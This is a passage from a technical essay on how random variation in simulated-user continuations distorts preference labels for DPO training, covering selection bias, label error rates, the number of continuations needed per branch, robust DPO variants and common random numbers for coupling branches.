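The simulated user mentioned the bookshop in the run where turn A scored 9, but not in turn B's run. In statistics, a confounder is a factor that influences both which option a case receives and how the case turns out. If doctors give a new drug mainly to their healthiest patients, for example, health confounds the comparison with the old drug, and a larger study that assigns patients the same way will have the same bias. The simulated user's openness isn't a confounder here because it didn't influence which turn the user received.

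Branched simulation avoids this because the developer sets the reply in each branch and the simulator's random draws don't favour either one. This is why Wu and colleagues describe their score as an estimate of a causal effect.

Part of the user's openness is an effect of turn A, since people are more likely to describe their experience when someone asks about the job. That part should count toward A's branch value. The rest is noise, because it helps A in some runs and B in others, and its effect on the score difference averages out to zero. It would be confounding if the developer gave cooperative personas more often to branches that contain a question.

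Noise that averages to zero can still cause a systematic error if a later step treats high and low scores differently. Pipelines do this when they select candidates with extreme scores, reuse the winner's conversation, or reduce two scores to a winner and a loser. Sampling more continuations shrinks all of these errors but doesn't reduce simulator bias.

### Picking the luckiest and unluckiest candidates

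If two candidates have exactly the same branch value and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, their scores after one continuation each will differ by 0.34 on average. The winner's score will be an average of 0.17 above its true value, and the loser's 0.17 below. The average gap between the best and worst scores grows to 0.62 with four equal candidates and 0.85 with eight.

A filter on the score gap removes few of the pairs whose scores differ only by chance. Suppose chance alone gives the scores of Baruch and colleagues a standard deviation of 0.30, which is less than the scores' total spread after any round. Their minimum gap of 0.1 would then keep 81% of pairs of equally good replies. If the pipeline instead paired the highest- and lowest-scoring of four equally good replies, the filter would keep more than 99% of such pairs.

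The filter also does little to reduce wrong labels when the branches really differ in value. With branch values of 0.60 and 0.50 and one continuation each, it lowers the share of wrong labels from 41% to 39%. A threshold of 0.5 would discard three quarters of the pairs, and 31% of the remaining labels would still be wrong.

If the candidates really do differ, selecting the pair with the largest score gap has a benefit, because that pair is more likely than a random one to have a large difference in value. But the size of the recorded gap no longer measures that difference. In the training data of Wu and colleagues, chosen replies in mathematics had an average score of 0.863 and rejected ones 0.547, a gap of 0.316. Suppose the assistant solves a problem half the time, whichever reply it starts with. If the score counts only whether the final answer is correct, the mean scores of two such replies,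 each with three continuations, would differ by 0.31 on average through luck alone. Few problems have exactly even odds, and the trained models improved on all three tasks, so the labels must contain some real information, but the reported gap isn't enough to tell how much. A developer could find out by running new continuations for the selected pairs, because the gap in the new scores would be free of the selection effect.

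### A lucky user message in the next prefix

Both methods continue from the chosen reply to label the next pair. Baruch and colleagues ask the simulator for a new user message, while Wu and colleagues reuse the first user message from one of the simulated futures that made the chosen reply win.

In the cover letter example, with one continuation per candidate, turn A wins only if the user answers the question, because its other possible score, 5, is lower than any score turn B can get. If the pipeline reuses that user's message, every conversation that continues from turn A contains a cooperative answer and never "just guess", although 30% of these simulated users would say it. The labels at the next turn are correct for their prefixes, but the assistant gets no practice at handling a user who has just refused to answer.

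Averaging over several continuations weakens the effect. Suppose the developer runs three continuations per candidate, as Wu and colleagues do, and reuses the user message from one of turn A's three, picked at random. When turn A wins, that message is cooperative 76% of the time, not far from the true 70%. The effect would be larger for replies that win only with unusual luck. Generating a new user message takes one extra call to the simulator and removes the effect entirely.

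The reply itself may also have won by luck, and the new message doesn't change which reply was chosen. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem too by branching from random points in ordinary conversations, so scores don't influence which prefixes enter the training data.

### Winning often and winning by a lot

The most serious of these errors arises because the label records which turn won but not by how much. Suppose the assistant asks a question in turn A, which always leads to a score of 0.5. In turn B, it guesses what the user wants. If the guess is right, which happens 70% of the time, the score is 0.6 because the user is saved a step. Otherwise the result is useless and scores 0. Turn B's expected score is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so asking is better. But B wins 70% of comparisons when each turn is continued only once.

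The normal formula would predict only 39% wrong labels here. With normally distributed scores, the share of wrong labels can never exceed 50%, so most labels are right and collecting more pairs makes the correct preference clearer. In this example most labels are wrong, so a larger dataset would only teach the assistant to guess with more confidence. Averaging within each branch does help, because with three continuations B's average exceeds 0.5 only if all three guesses are right, which happens 34% of the time.

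Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse this problem for human annotators. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the training data. In one of their examples, an assistant advises students on college admissions. Most users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a minority needs it badly. Training on their comparisons teaches the assistant to leave the grant out, even though mentioning it does more good on average. A simulated user's random draws are also hidden context, because the preference pair omits the continuation.

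Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another option. A model trained on numerical scores with squared error learns each option's average score instead. The two rankings agree if the noise has the same well-behaved distribution for every option. That condition is doubtful for a question and a guess because their outcomes vary in different ways. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average score from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

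*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends the result to DPO and points out that an option's Borda count depends on which alternatives it is compared with. In one example, two types of user disagree about three responses, and DPO's order of the first two reverses when the third makes up 4% of the sampled alternatives instead of 2%. In branched conversations, the way a developer samples candidate turns can therefore affect which of two good replies the assistant learns to prefer.

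### What DPO learns from a noisy label

The DPO loss shows exactly where the size of a win disappears. Suppose many comparable pairs contain turns A and B, and a share $p$ of the labels mark B as chosen. Write $m=\beta[\log\rho(B)-\log\rho(A)]$ for the policy's margin in favour of B. The average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m).$$

Its slope with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m)-p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m)=p$. Solving for the log-ratios gives

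$$\log\rho(B)-\log\rho(A)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The right side is the log-odds of the label divided by $\beta$, and the branch values affect it only through $p$. For the risky guess, $p$ is 0.7 and the log-odds are 0.85 in favour of guessing. With labels from three continuations, $p$ is 0.34 and the log-odds are −0.65, so the policy learns to ask.

Even when DPO learns the right direction, the strength of the preference depends on the number of continuations per branch. With branch values of 0.60 and 0.50 and $\beta=0.1$, the log-ratios should differ by 3.8 if the labels come from one continuation per branch and by 22 if they come from thirty. The policy then learns a preference almost six times as strong for the same replies and the same difference in value. If a pair has no comparable neighbours, its single label makes $p$ equal to 1, and the loss keeps falling as the margin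 grows, whether the label is right or wrong.

The squared loss of Gao and colleagues instead fits the average score difference. For the risky guess, B scores 0.1 more than A in 70% of pairs and 0.5 less in the rest, so the average is 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.08, which correctly favours asking. This target stays the same with one continuation or thirty, but the noise remains. Single differences have a standard deviation of 0.27, so it takes almost 50 comparable pairs to reduce the typical error of their average to 0.04, half the size of the true difference. A squared loss also depends on the judge's scale. If the judge gives a useless letter 0.3 instead of 0, guessing comes out ahead.

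### Attempts to make DPO robust

Human preference data also contain many wrong labels. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in a widely used collection are wrong. They prove that random label flips do little harm if the two kinds of example in the data are clearly separated and there are enough of them. The condition becomes stricter as the error rate approaches 50%. By their bound, going from 34% wrong labels to 41% almost triples the number of pairs needed. The result assumes that most labels are still right after the flips, so it does not cover the case of the risky guess.

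The early remedies assumed one known error rate $\varepsilon$ for the whole dataset. cDPO treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$, which stops the margin from growing without limit. rDPO subtracts the expected effect of flipped labels, so that the average loss is the same as with clean labels. This requires dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$, which at an error rate of 41% multiplies the loss and its noise by more than five. A single rate also suits branched conversations poorly, because near-equal pairs are mislabeled far more often than clear ones.

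Later methods estimate how reliable each pair is. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns a weight for every pair. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the policy to correct labels during training. It trains on a label as usual if the policy's margin strongly agrees with it, and mostly in the opposite direction if the margin strongly contradicts it. If the margin is close to average, the method discourages a strong preference either way.

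Cho and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in a dataset, trained models on it with several methods, and compared each model with one trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. Their method, PLC-DPO, won 62% of comparisons on a set of 80 questions. ROPO, an older method that filters suspicious pairs, won 57%, a difference of four questions that could easily be chance. Four other methods won between 27% and 39%. Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and test, most without added noise, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons against models trained with ordinary DPO on the same data, and the next-best method won 55.5%.

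This approach has a weakness for branched conversations because it uses what the policy has already learned to decide which labels are wrong. If asking usually wins, a pair in which asking rightly loses looks mislabeled, and the method may reverse it. Robust training can also perform worse than ordinary training when there is little noise to correct. In a test with preferences about how to prioritize patients for health workers' visits, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that ordinary DPO beat two robust versions on clean labels but lost to them on noisy ones.

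Another line of work keeps the labels unchanged and reduces the variance of what the model learns from them. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train a second, more flexible model to predict preferences, then use its predictions on many new pairs of replies to steady the main model's training. Annotators' labels are expensive, so getting more out of each is valuable. But the method aims at the same solution as ordinary training, so in the example of the risky guess, the model would still learn to guess, just from fewer pairs.

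All these methods start from the label because human annotators usually supply nothing else. A developer who simulates branches also has the scores, and can measure their spread by running a few branches many times. The developer can then give each pair its own soft target, like the ones Arnesen and colleagues use for debates, but scaled to the measured noise. For the risky guess, the difference between single scores has a standard deviation of 0.27. B's target is therefore $\Phi(0.1/0.27)$, or 64%, when B wins by 0.1, and 3% when it loses by 0.5. The average target is 0.7 × 64% + 0.3 × 3%, or about 46%, so DPO would now train the model to ask, even with one continuation per branch.

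## How many continuations each branch needs

A developer who wants reliable labels can set a limit on the label error and solve the label-error formula for the number of continuations per branch:

$$n = 2s^2\left(\frac{z}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

As before, $s$ is the standard deviation of scores within a branch, and $\Delta$ is the gap between the two branch values. $z$ depends only on the target label error. For a target of 5%, $z$ is 1.645, because a standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 with probability 5%.

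For the branches worth 0.60 and 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.30, the formula gives 2 × 0.09 × 16.45² = 48.7, or 49 continuations per branch and 98 per preference pair. If each continuation runs for two exchanges, as in CollabLLM, labeling one pair takes 392 simulated messages. With CollabLLM's three continuations per candidate, it takes 24 messages.

| Target label error | Gap 0.03 | Gap 0.05 | Gap 0.10 | Gap 0.30 |
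|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 142 | 51 | 13 | 2 |
| 10% | 329 | 119 | 30 | 4 |
| 5% | 542 | 195 | 49 | 6 |
| 1% | 1,083 | 390 | 98 | 11 |

Halving the gap between two branches' average scores quadruples the number of continuations each branch needs. Pass-or-fail scores need even more continuations because they vary more. If one branch leads to working code 60% of the time and the other 50%, each branch needs 133 continuations to reduce the chance of labeling the worse branch as better to 5%.

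The developer can measure $s$ in advance but not $\Delta$, which the simulation is meant to estimate. In practice, the formula therefore gives the number of continuations needed for the smallest gap the developer cares about.

Adding continuations reduces chance error, but it also makes the labels reflect the simulator's bias more consistently. Suppose real users' values for two turns are 0.60 and 0.50, but the simulator overrates the worse turn by 0.15, giving it 0.65. Judged by what real users would prefer, 55% of labels are then wrong with one continuation per branch, and 80% with 49.

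### Many uncertain labels or a few reliable ones

Not every label has to be reliable, because training combines thousands of them. Projects with human annotators also have to choose between labelling more examples and labelling each one more times. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) compares ways to allocate 12,000 annotations, including labelling 12,000 examples once each and 4,000 examples three times each.

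Suppose a developer can run 3,000 continuations of each kind of branch, and every pair has the gap of 0.10 from the example. They could build 3,000 pairs with one continuation per branch, 100 pairs with thirty, or something in between. Let $e$ be the label error and $N$ the number of pairs. On average, right labels outnumber wrong ones by $(1-2e)N$. Labels assigned by coin flip would typically produce an excess of about $\sqrt N$ one way or the other. The ratio of these two excesses, $(1-2e)\sqrt N$, measures how clearly the real preference stands out in the pooled data.

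| Continuations per branch | Pairs | Excess of right labels | Typical excess from coin flips | Ratio | Ratio divided by √3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 559 | 55 | 10.2 | 0.186 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 317 | 32 | 10.0 | 0.183 |
| 10 | 300 | 163 | 17 | 9.4 | 0.172 |
| 30 | 100 | 80 | 10 | 8.0 | 0.147 |

The last column, which removes the effect of the budget's size, hardly changes between one continuation and ten, although the label error falls from 41% to 23%. For small gaps, $1-2e$ is approximately $\Delta\sqrt{n}/(s\sqrt{\pi})$, so it grows with $\sqrt{n}$. The number of pairs, $N$, is the budget divided by $n$, so $\sqrt{N}$ shrinks by the same factor and the two effects cancel. With a gap of 0.30 they would not cancel, and the last column would fall from 0.52 with one continuation to 0.18 with thirty, because most of the thirty continuations go to labels that were already right.

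Coin-flip labels are a sensible baseline when every pair has a different prefix, because a policy can pick up accidental patterns in the prefixes' topics and wording whether or not the labels are right. If all the continuations belonged to the same two branches, averaging their scores would be better than taking a majority vote. A majority vote among thirty labels, each based on one continuation per branch, is wrong about 15% of the time. A single label based on the average of thirty continuations per branch is wrong 10% of the time, because averaging also uses the size of each win.

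The squared loss of Gao and colleagues keeps the sizes of the score differences, which strengthens the argument for one continuation per branch. The random error in the pooled average depends only on the total number of continuations, and spreading them over more pairs also covers more kinds of conversation. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves a similar result for estimating a policy's average score over many prompts. If every sampled reply uses the same amount of the budget, the error bound is lowest with one reply per prompt, because further replies to the same prompts don't reduce the error from sampling too few prompts.

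### When extra continuations are worth the cost

The calculation for winner-only labels assumes that errors in different pairs are independent. They aren't if one unusually cooperative simulated user appears in many pairs, or if a lucky message becomes part of later prefixes. A thousand labels may then contain little more information than a hundred. The calculation also assumes that the policy applies what it learns about clarifying questions in one conversation to others, because a policy that memorizes each pair separately also memorizes the wrong labels.

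Extra pairs can make up for noisy labels only if most of the labels are right. When most single-continuation labels are wrong, as with the risky guess, averaging over a few continuations per branch can correct errors that would remain however many pairs were added.

The best number of continuations also depends on the cost of the prefix. If a pair's prefix ends several exchanges into a conversation, the developer has to simulate those exchanges first. If the prefix costs as much as one continuation, three to six continuations per branch are best in the 0.10 example, though on the pooled measure they are only about 12% better than one. If the prefix costs as much as eight continuations, the best number is about 13, and anything from 10 to 20 does nearly as well. One continuation per branch then gives only a little over half as much signal as the best number for the same money.

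Tang and colleagues give a rule for averages that also allows for differences between prompts:

$$K^*\approx\max\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{prompt}}}{c_{\text{reply}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}}\right\}$$

The first fraction is the cost of a new prompt relative to another reply. The second is the variance between replies to one prompt relative to the variance between prompts. To apply the rule to score differences, count a pair of continuations, one from each branch, as one reply. Random variation between continuations gives each pair's score difference a variance of 2 × 0.09 = 0.18. If the true gap varies across prefixes with a standard deviation of 0.20, and a prefix costs as much as eight continuations (four pairs), the rule gives √(4 × 0.18 / 0.04), or about four continuations per branch. This is fewer than 13 because the rule also takes into account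 the value of adding new prefixes.

Some evidence from testing suggests that reusing a prefix is worthwhile when it takes a lot of compute to generate. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) looks for errors in agents that talk to simulated users. It compares twelve full conversations with eight full conversations plus four branches from saved points in them. Choosing good branching points raised the rate of errors found by 11%, and steering the simulated user towards unusual messages brought the gain to 19%. Estimating a branch's value is a different aim, though, and requires typical user messages.

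Extra continuations also help when prefixes are scarce, for instance because the developer has only a few hundred realistic user goals. The developer can't use the budget to add more independent pairs in that case, but can use it to make the existing ones more accurate.

Training repeatedly on the same label is another reason to run more continuations per branch. Wu and colleagues train eight times on their pre-generated DPO pairs but only once on the pairs that the model generates during training. If a pre-generated pair has the wrong label, all eight passes repeat the same error, so the errors can't cancel out. A developer could make the errors independent by running a new continuation and relabeling the pair for each pass.

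The largest experiments on this kind of trade-off come from mathematics, and they support using more samples per problem than the simple calculation does. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to train three language models by reinforcement learning, varying the number of answers sampled per problem, problems per batch and updates. The best number of answers per problem grew with the total compute budget and then levelled off. It levelled off at 256 with only 500 problems and at 512 with 6,000 fairly easy problems, where even 2,048 answers per problem brought no further improvement.

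They attribute this to interference between problems, where an update that helps with one can make the model worse at another. With few answers per problem, the trained model almost never solved some problems, including ones it had originally solved at least 30% of the time. More answers per problem spread the progress more evenly. They recommend fewer problems with more answers each if training can go through the problems repeatedly, and more problems if it can't.

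Interference is a good reason to doubt that a policy pools labels across prefixes as well as the calculation assumes. But the number 512 doesn't apply to branched conversations. Each answer that Cheng and colleagues sample gives the model new text to learn from, while an extra continuation only makes the score of an existing candidate turn more precise.

### What the pipelines do

Work on mathematics had already estimated the value of an intermediate step by finishing the task from it several times. Math-Shepherd (2023) labels each step of a solution by having a model complete the solution from that step and checking how often the final answer is right. VinePPO (2024) uses such completions during reinforcement learning, in place of a second model that predicts how well a partial solution will turn out. In this work, all the randomness comes from the model writing the solution, and a program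 can check the result. With a simulated user, the user's replies also vary, and the conversations are often scored by a less reliable judge.

For each of their three tasks, Wu and colleagues report the average score of the chosen and rejected replies, with standard deviations:

| Task | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0.312 ± 0.104 | 0.246 ± 0.113 | 0.066 |
| Code | 0.494 ± 0.621 | 0.207 ± 0.763 | 0.287 |
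| Mathematics | 0.863 ± 0.524 | 0.547 ± 0.502 | 0.316 |

These figures can't give a reliable sample size. For documents, putting a gap of 0.066 and a standard deviation of about 0.11 into the sample-size formula gives 15 continuations for a label error of 5%. But the formula needs the spread across continuations of one reply, and the table only gives the spread across replies in different conversations. An easy problem raises the scores of both replies in a pair, which adds to the spread in the table without making the two replies harder to compare. The gap is also too large, since some replies were chosen partly because their scores were lucky. The two errors have opposite effects, so 15 could be too high or too low.

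Wu and colleagues compared different depths, but they also did not test whether three continuations per candidate is a good number. There seems to be no published study that varies only the number of simulated-user continuations per candidate turn, so the choice of three rests on cost and on general arguments like the ones above.

A newer method, from *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), also averages over several continuations, but their number can be misleading. The method trains a model to ask for missing information, such as the budget of a user who wants a laptop. Before training, it builds a graph of possible conversations. At each point, a strong model proposes several questions, and a simulated user who knows the full request answers each one. Conversations that have uncovered the same facts merge into one point, so different branches can share later turns.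 To score a question, the method samples $K$ paths through the rest of the graph and averages their results, where each result is the quality of the final answer minus a penalty for each turn.

Raising $K$ averages over more choices of later questions, but the user's answer to each question stays fixed because the simulator wrote it only once. An unusual answer therefore affects every path that passes through it. The effect is probably small here, since the simulated user follows strict rules and reveals a fact only if a question matches it. With a more talkative or moody simulated user, a large $K$ would make the estimate seem more reliable than it is.

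### More candidates instead of more continuations

A developer can also use the budget to sample more candidate turns per prefix and then pair the best with the worst. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this for single replies, without a simulated user, in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. They sampled between 5 and 400 replies to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring replies. They then measured how often a GPT-4-style automatic judge chose the trained model's answers to the 805 questions in AlpacaEval 2, correcting for length.

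Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 23.8% before training. After training, its win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. All four trained versions were much better than the original model, but the one trained with 400 samples did worse than the one trained with 5. A win rate measured on 805 questions varies by almost 2 points by chance, so the small rise from 5 to 20 samples may be due to chance. The later fall is more convincing because a second experiment suggests its cause.

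In that experiment, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 replies per prompt and picked seven of them: the best, the worst, and the ones closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. From each of four starting models, they trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing the best reply with the worst gave 43.1%. Replacing the worst with the reply two standard deviations below the mean gave 48.1%. Pairs that were too close together also did badly. Pairing the replies one and two standard deviations above the mean gave 34.6%.

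They attribute the harm to overfitting. The best-and-worst pairs had the lowest training loss, because the policy easily distinguishes an extremely bad reply from a good one and learns little from doing so. They instead pair the best of all the samples with the worst of only five. With 400 samples, this raised the win rate from 42.0% to 49.1%.

Simulated continuations add noise to this problem. Suppose the branch values of candidate turns have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the scores of single continuations from the same turn have a standard deviation of 0.30. With twenty continuations to spend on a prefix, a developer could try twenty candidates once each or five candidates four times each. The chosen and rejected turns would differ in true value by an average of 0.12 with twenty candidates and 0.13 with five. The developer would therefore pay to generate fifteen extra candidates without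 any benefit.

### Spending more on close pairs

A fixed number of continuations is wasteful if some pairs of branches have a clear winner after a few and others remain close after fifty. The developer can instead run one continuation of each branch at a time, add up the score differences, and stop when one branch is far enough ahead. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the required lead in the 1940s. For a gap of 0.10, a standard deviation of 0.30 and a label error of 5%, the total lead has to reach 2.65 points.

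With this rule, pairs with a gap of 0.10 take about 27 rounds on average instead of 49, and pairs with a gap of 0.30 take about 10. Exact ties take almost 50 if there is no limit on the number of rounds. A developer could drop all pairs that are still undecided after 49 rounds, but that would remove about a tenth of the pairs with a gap of 0.10 and only about a third of the ties, leaving the other ties with labels decided by chance.

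Scores from a run that stops when one branch is well ahead need a correction before they can be used with a squared loss. Such a run often stops just after a lucky score, so the average difference between the branches at that point tends to be too large.

Several recent methods divide a sampling budget unevenly in reinforcement learning for mathematics and similar tasks:

- *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) first samples a few answers per problem. It keeps the problems whose success rate lies in a set range and spends the rest of the budget on them.
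- *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) also starts with a few answers per problem, then gives the remaining ones to the problems where it expects another attempt to help most.
- *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) plans the budget over the whole of training, so a problem can get many answers in one pass and few in another.

These methods need to be adapted before they can be used for continuations instead of answers. When a model solves a problem half the time, it learns from the contrast between its right and wrong answers. But variation among continuations of the same candidate turn only makes that turn's value harder to measure. A rule that spends the budget wherever scores vary most would therefore favour the noisiest branches, even when their values are equal. For branched conversations, the rule has to consider the gap between the branches' values as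 well as the spread of scores within each branch.

The policy itself may help a developer decide which pairs are worth continuing. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that, when labels were limited, it was better to label pairs with a small predicted difference in reward and to use more of the labels in early rounds of training. Xiao and colleagues got poor results from close pairs, but they measured closeness differently. Their reward model had already given both replies nearly equal scores, whereas the 2024 paper used a difference predicted before labelling, which can be small because the model is still uncertain which reply is better. A developer could start with pairs that the policy can't yet rank, run a few continuations of each, and run more only for those where a difference begins to show.

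## Giving both branches the same user and the same random draws

The sample sizes so far assume that chance affects each branch separately, so the simulated user may be chatty after turn A and curt after turn B. Comparing the branches takes fewer conversations if both get the same random draws. If the user is curt in both, much of the effect of that curtness disappears when the developer subtracts one score from the other. Simulation researchers have used this technique, called common random numbers, since the 1950s.

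### How much shared luck saves

For the scores of one continuation of each branch,

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_A-R_B)=\mathrm{Var}(R_A)+\mathrm{Var}(R_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R_A,R_B).$$

The covariance is positive if the two branches tend to do well in the same runs. If both scores have standard deviation $s$ and correlation $r$, the variance of the difference is $2s^2(1-r)$, and the number of continuations needed shrinks by the factor $1-r$. The estimate stays unbiased. For branches worth 0.60 and 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.30:

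| Correlation | Standard deviation of the difference | Label error, one continuation per branch | Continuations per branch for 5% label error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 41% | 49 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 39% | 37 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 37% | 25 |
| 0.75 | 0.21 | 32% | 13 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 23% | 5 |

A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of continuations the developer needs, but it barely improves a label based on one continuation per branch. A negative correlation raises the number needed, to 64 per branch at −0.3. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which tests the idea in an economic simulation, likewise finds that pairing helps only when outcomes are positively correlated.

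*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) reports that sharing random draws between disease simulations reduced the number of runs needed to less than a tenth of the usual number for some applications. The saving is probably smaller for conversations, because a different reply changes the context for everything the user writes next, while a new vaccine leaves much of a simulated population's life unchanged.

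### The same hidden user

The user is the easiest thing to share. Before branching, the developer writes down the user's goal, persona and relevant facts, and gives the simulator the same description in both branches. Most of the pipelines above already share the goal. But the simulator fills in any traits missing from the description separately in each branch. If the description doesn't specify whether the user answers questions or says "just guess", the user can be patient in one branch and impatient in the other.

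Suppose half the users want a letter that is hard to write, which lowers either branch's score by one point, and the other half want an easy one, which raises it by one point. With the assistant and judge noise assumed earlier, the score difference between turns A and B has a variance of 7.48 if each branch gets its own user. If both branches get the same user, the variance is 5.48, or 27% less.

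Sharing the user does not help when users differ in patience, as in the earlier example. An impatient user lowers turn A's value from 7.8 to 5.8 and leaves turn B's at 6.4, so the covariance is zero and the spread of the difference between the turns stays the same. If impatient users also liked the instant letter better than patient ones do, the covariance would be negative and sharing the user would increase the spread. That increase would reflect a real disagreement between users about which turn is better, which a developer would want to know about.

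A developer who averages over several pairs of continuations to get a label for users in general should draw a new user for each pair. If the same user appeared in every pair, the label would be accurate only for that user.

### The same random numbers

Two copies of the same user can still write different messages, because the simulator draws each token at random. To share those draws, the developer needs a sampler that keeps the randomness apart from the probabilities. The Gumbel-max sampler does this in three steps:

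1. The model assigns a probability $p$ to every possible next token.
2. For each token, the computer draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and converts it to $g=-\ln(-\ln u)$, which follows a bell-like but lopsided distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel.
3. The sampler adds $g$ to $\ln p$ and picks the token with the highest total.

This procedure selects each token with exactly its probability $p$. The developer can save the values of $g$ and reuse them with other probabilities.

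Suppose the first token of the user's next message must be one of three, "The", "Just" or "Thanks". After turn A's question, their probabilities are 0.6 (as in "The museum job"), 0.3 ("Just guess") and 0.1. After turn B's letter, the probabilities are 0.3 ("The letter is too general"), 0.2 ("Just make it shorter") and 0.5.

| Token | $u$ | Noise $g$ | Total in branch A | Total in branch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
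| The | 0.50 | 0.37 | −0.14 | −0.84 |
| Just | 0.80 | 1.50 | **0.30** | **−0.11** |
| Thanks | 0.30 | −0.19 | −2.49 | −0.88 |

"Just" wins in both branches, although it is the likeliest token in neither. De Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, derive how often this happens. If the two branches give token $i$ the probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$, both pick token $k$ with probability

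$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{i\neq k}\max\left(p_i/p_k,\; q_i/q_k\right)}.$$

For the three tokens, this gives 30%, 18% and 10%, so the branches draw the same token 58% of the time. Independent draws would match 29% of the time, and no method could exceed 60% without changing the probabilities. But drawing the same token doesn't guarantee similar scores. "Just guess" lowers turn A's score by several points, while "Just make it shorter" lowers turn B's only slightly.

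Two branches with the same random seed can still use different random numbers for the same decision. A program usually takes all its random numbers from one stream, and as Klein and colleagues explain, once one simulation uses a number that the other doesn't, every later number serves a different purpose. One extra word in a user's message would cause this. They solve the problem by giving each decision its own stream. In a conversation, the developer could label each set of noise values with the number of the user's message and the token's position in it. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) stresses that such labels assume certain events are the same, and that only the modeller can decide which. It isn't obvious that a user's answer to a question in one branch and their reaction to a finished letter in the other are the same event.

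*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports that its commercial model provider returned different outputs even with a fixed seed. A developer who uses a commercial provider's model as the simulator, as Wu and colleagues did, can give both branches the same hidden user but may have no reliable way to give them the same random draws for sampling tokens.

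### What coupling achieves between two models

The best evidence on shared token noise comes from comparing models. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, give two models the same question and the same noise $U$, which they call coupled generation. If $U'$ is a second, independent set of noise values, the scores of models $m$ and $m'$ satisfy

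$$\mathrm{Var}[R_m(U)-R_{m'}(U')]=\mathrm{Var}[R_m(U)-R_{m'}(U)]+2\,\mathrm{Cov}[R_m(U),R_{m'}(U)].$$

This is the earlier variance formula rearranged, so sharing the random draws lowers the variance only when the covariance is positive. They prove that it is positive in two cases, both with answers one token long. In the first, only two answers are possible, both models give each a positive probability, and the sampler is "counterfactually stable". Roughly, this means that if a token was sampled, the same random draws will produce it again when its probability rises relative to the others. The Gumbel-max sampler has this property. In the second, any token is possible and exactly one is correct, the sampler is Gumbel-max, and the two models' probabilities are close enough.

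In the paper's experiments, a 1-billion- and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered multiple-choice questions in computer science. Coupling reached the same precision with 40% fewer samples for this pair, and with up to 75% fewer for more similar models. By the formula above, these reductions require correlations of about 0.4 and 0.75. For very different models, the correlation was close to zero and coupling did not reduce the number of samples needed.

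Coupling does not change the branches' average scores, but it changes how often one branch beats the other. Suppose branch A leads to working code 60% of the time and branch B 50%. With independent draws, only A works in 30% of comparisons and only B in 20%, so 40% of the resulting labels are wrong. In the two-answer case that Corvelo Benz and colleagues analyse, coupling changes these figures to 10% and zero. Every label is then right, but 90% of the comparisons are ties and produce no pair. By the signal measure of the previous section, coupling is still worthwhile, because the developer needs only a fifth as many comparisons. However, the worse turn never wins in the data used for DPO, so nothing in the labels stops DPO from turning a ten-point advantage into a near-certain preference.

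With more than two options, the ranking itself can differ between independent and coupled draws, even with unlimited samples. In an example by Corvelo Benz and colleagues, three models give the preferred answer to one prompt with probabilities 0.40, 0.48 and 0.50, and to another with probabilities 1.00, 0.90 and 0.89. The first model has the highest average, 0.70. When the models are ranked by how often each beats the others, the first model comes last with independent draws and first with coupled ones. The coupled ranking matches the order of the averages here. Ranking by wins minus losses would also give that order with either method, because for right-or-wrong answers, wins minus losses equals the gap in averages.

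The effect also appeared with longer answers. When GPT-4o judged answers to 500 open-ended questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed copy of it tied for first place with independent draws, but the original alone came first with coupled draws.

Using the same user and random draws for both branches doesn't fix the problem with the risky guess from the earlier section. Asking always scores 0.5 in that example, so it has no randomness to share with guessing, and guessing still wins 70% of the time.

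### From two models to two histories

Corvelo Benz and colleagues compare two models on one prompt, whereas a branched comparison gives one simulator two different histories. The savings may carry over, but that still needs to be tested.

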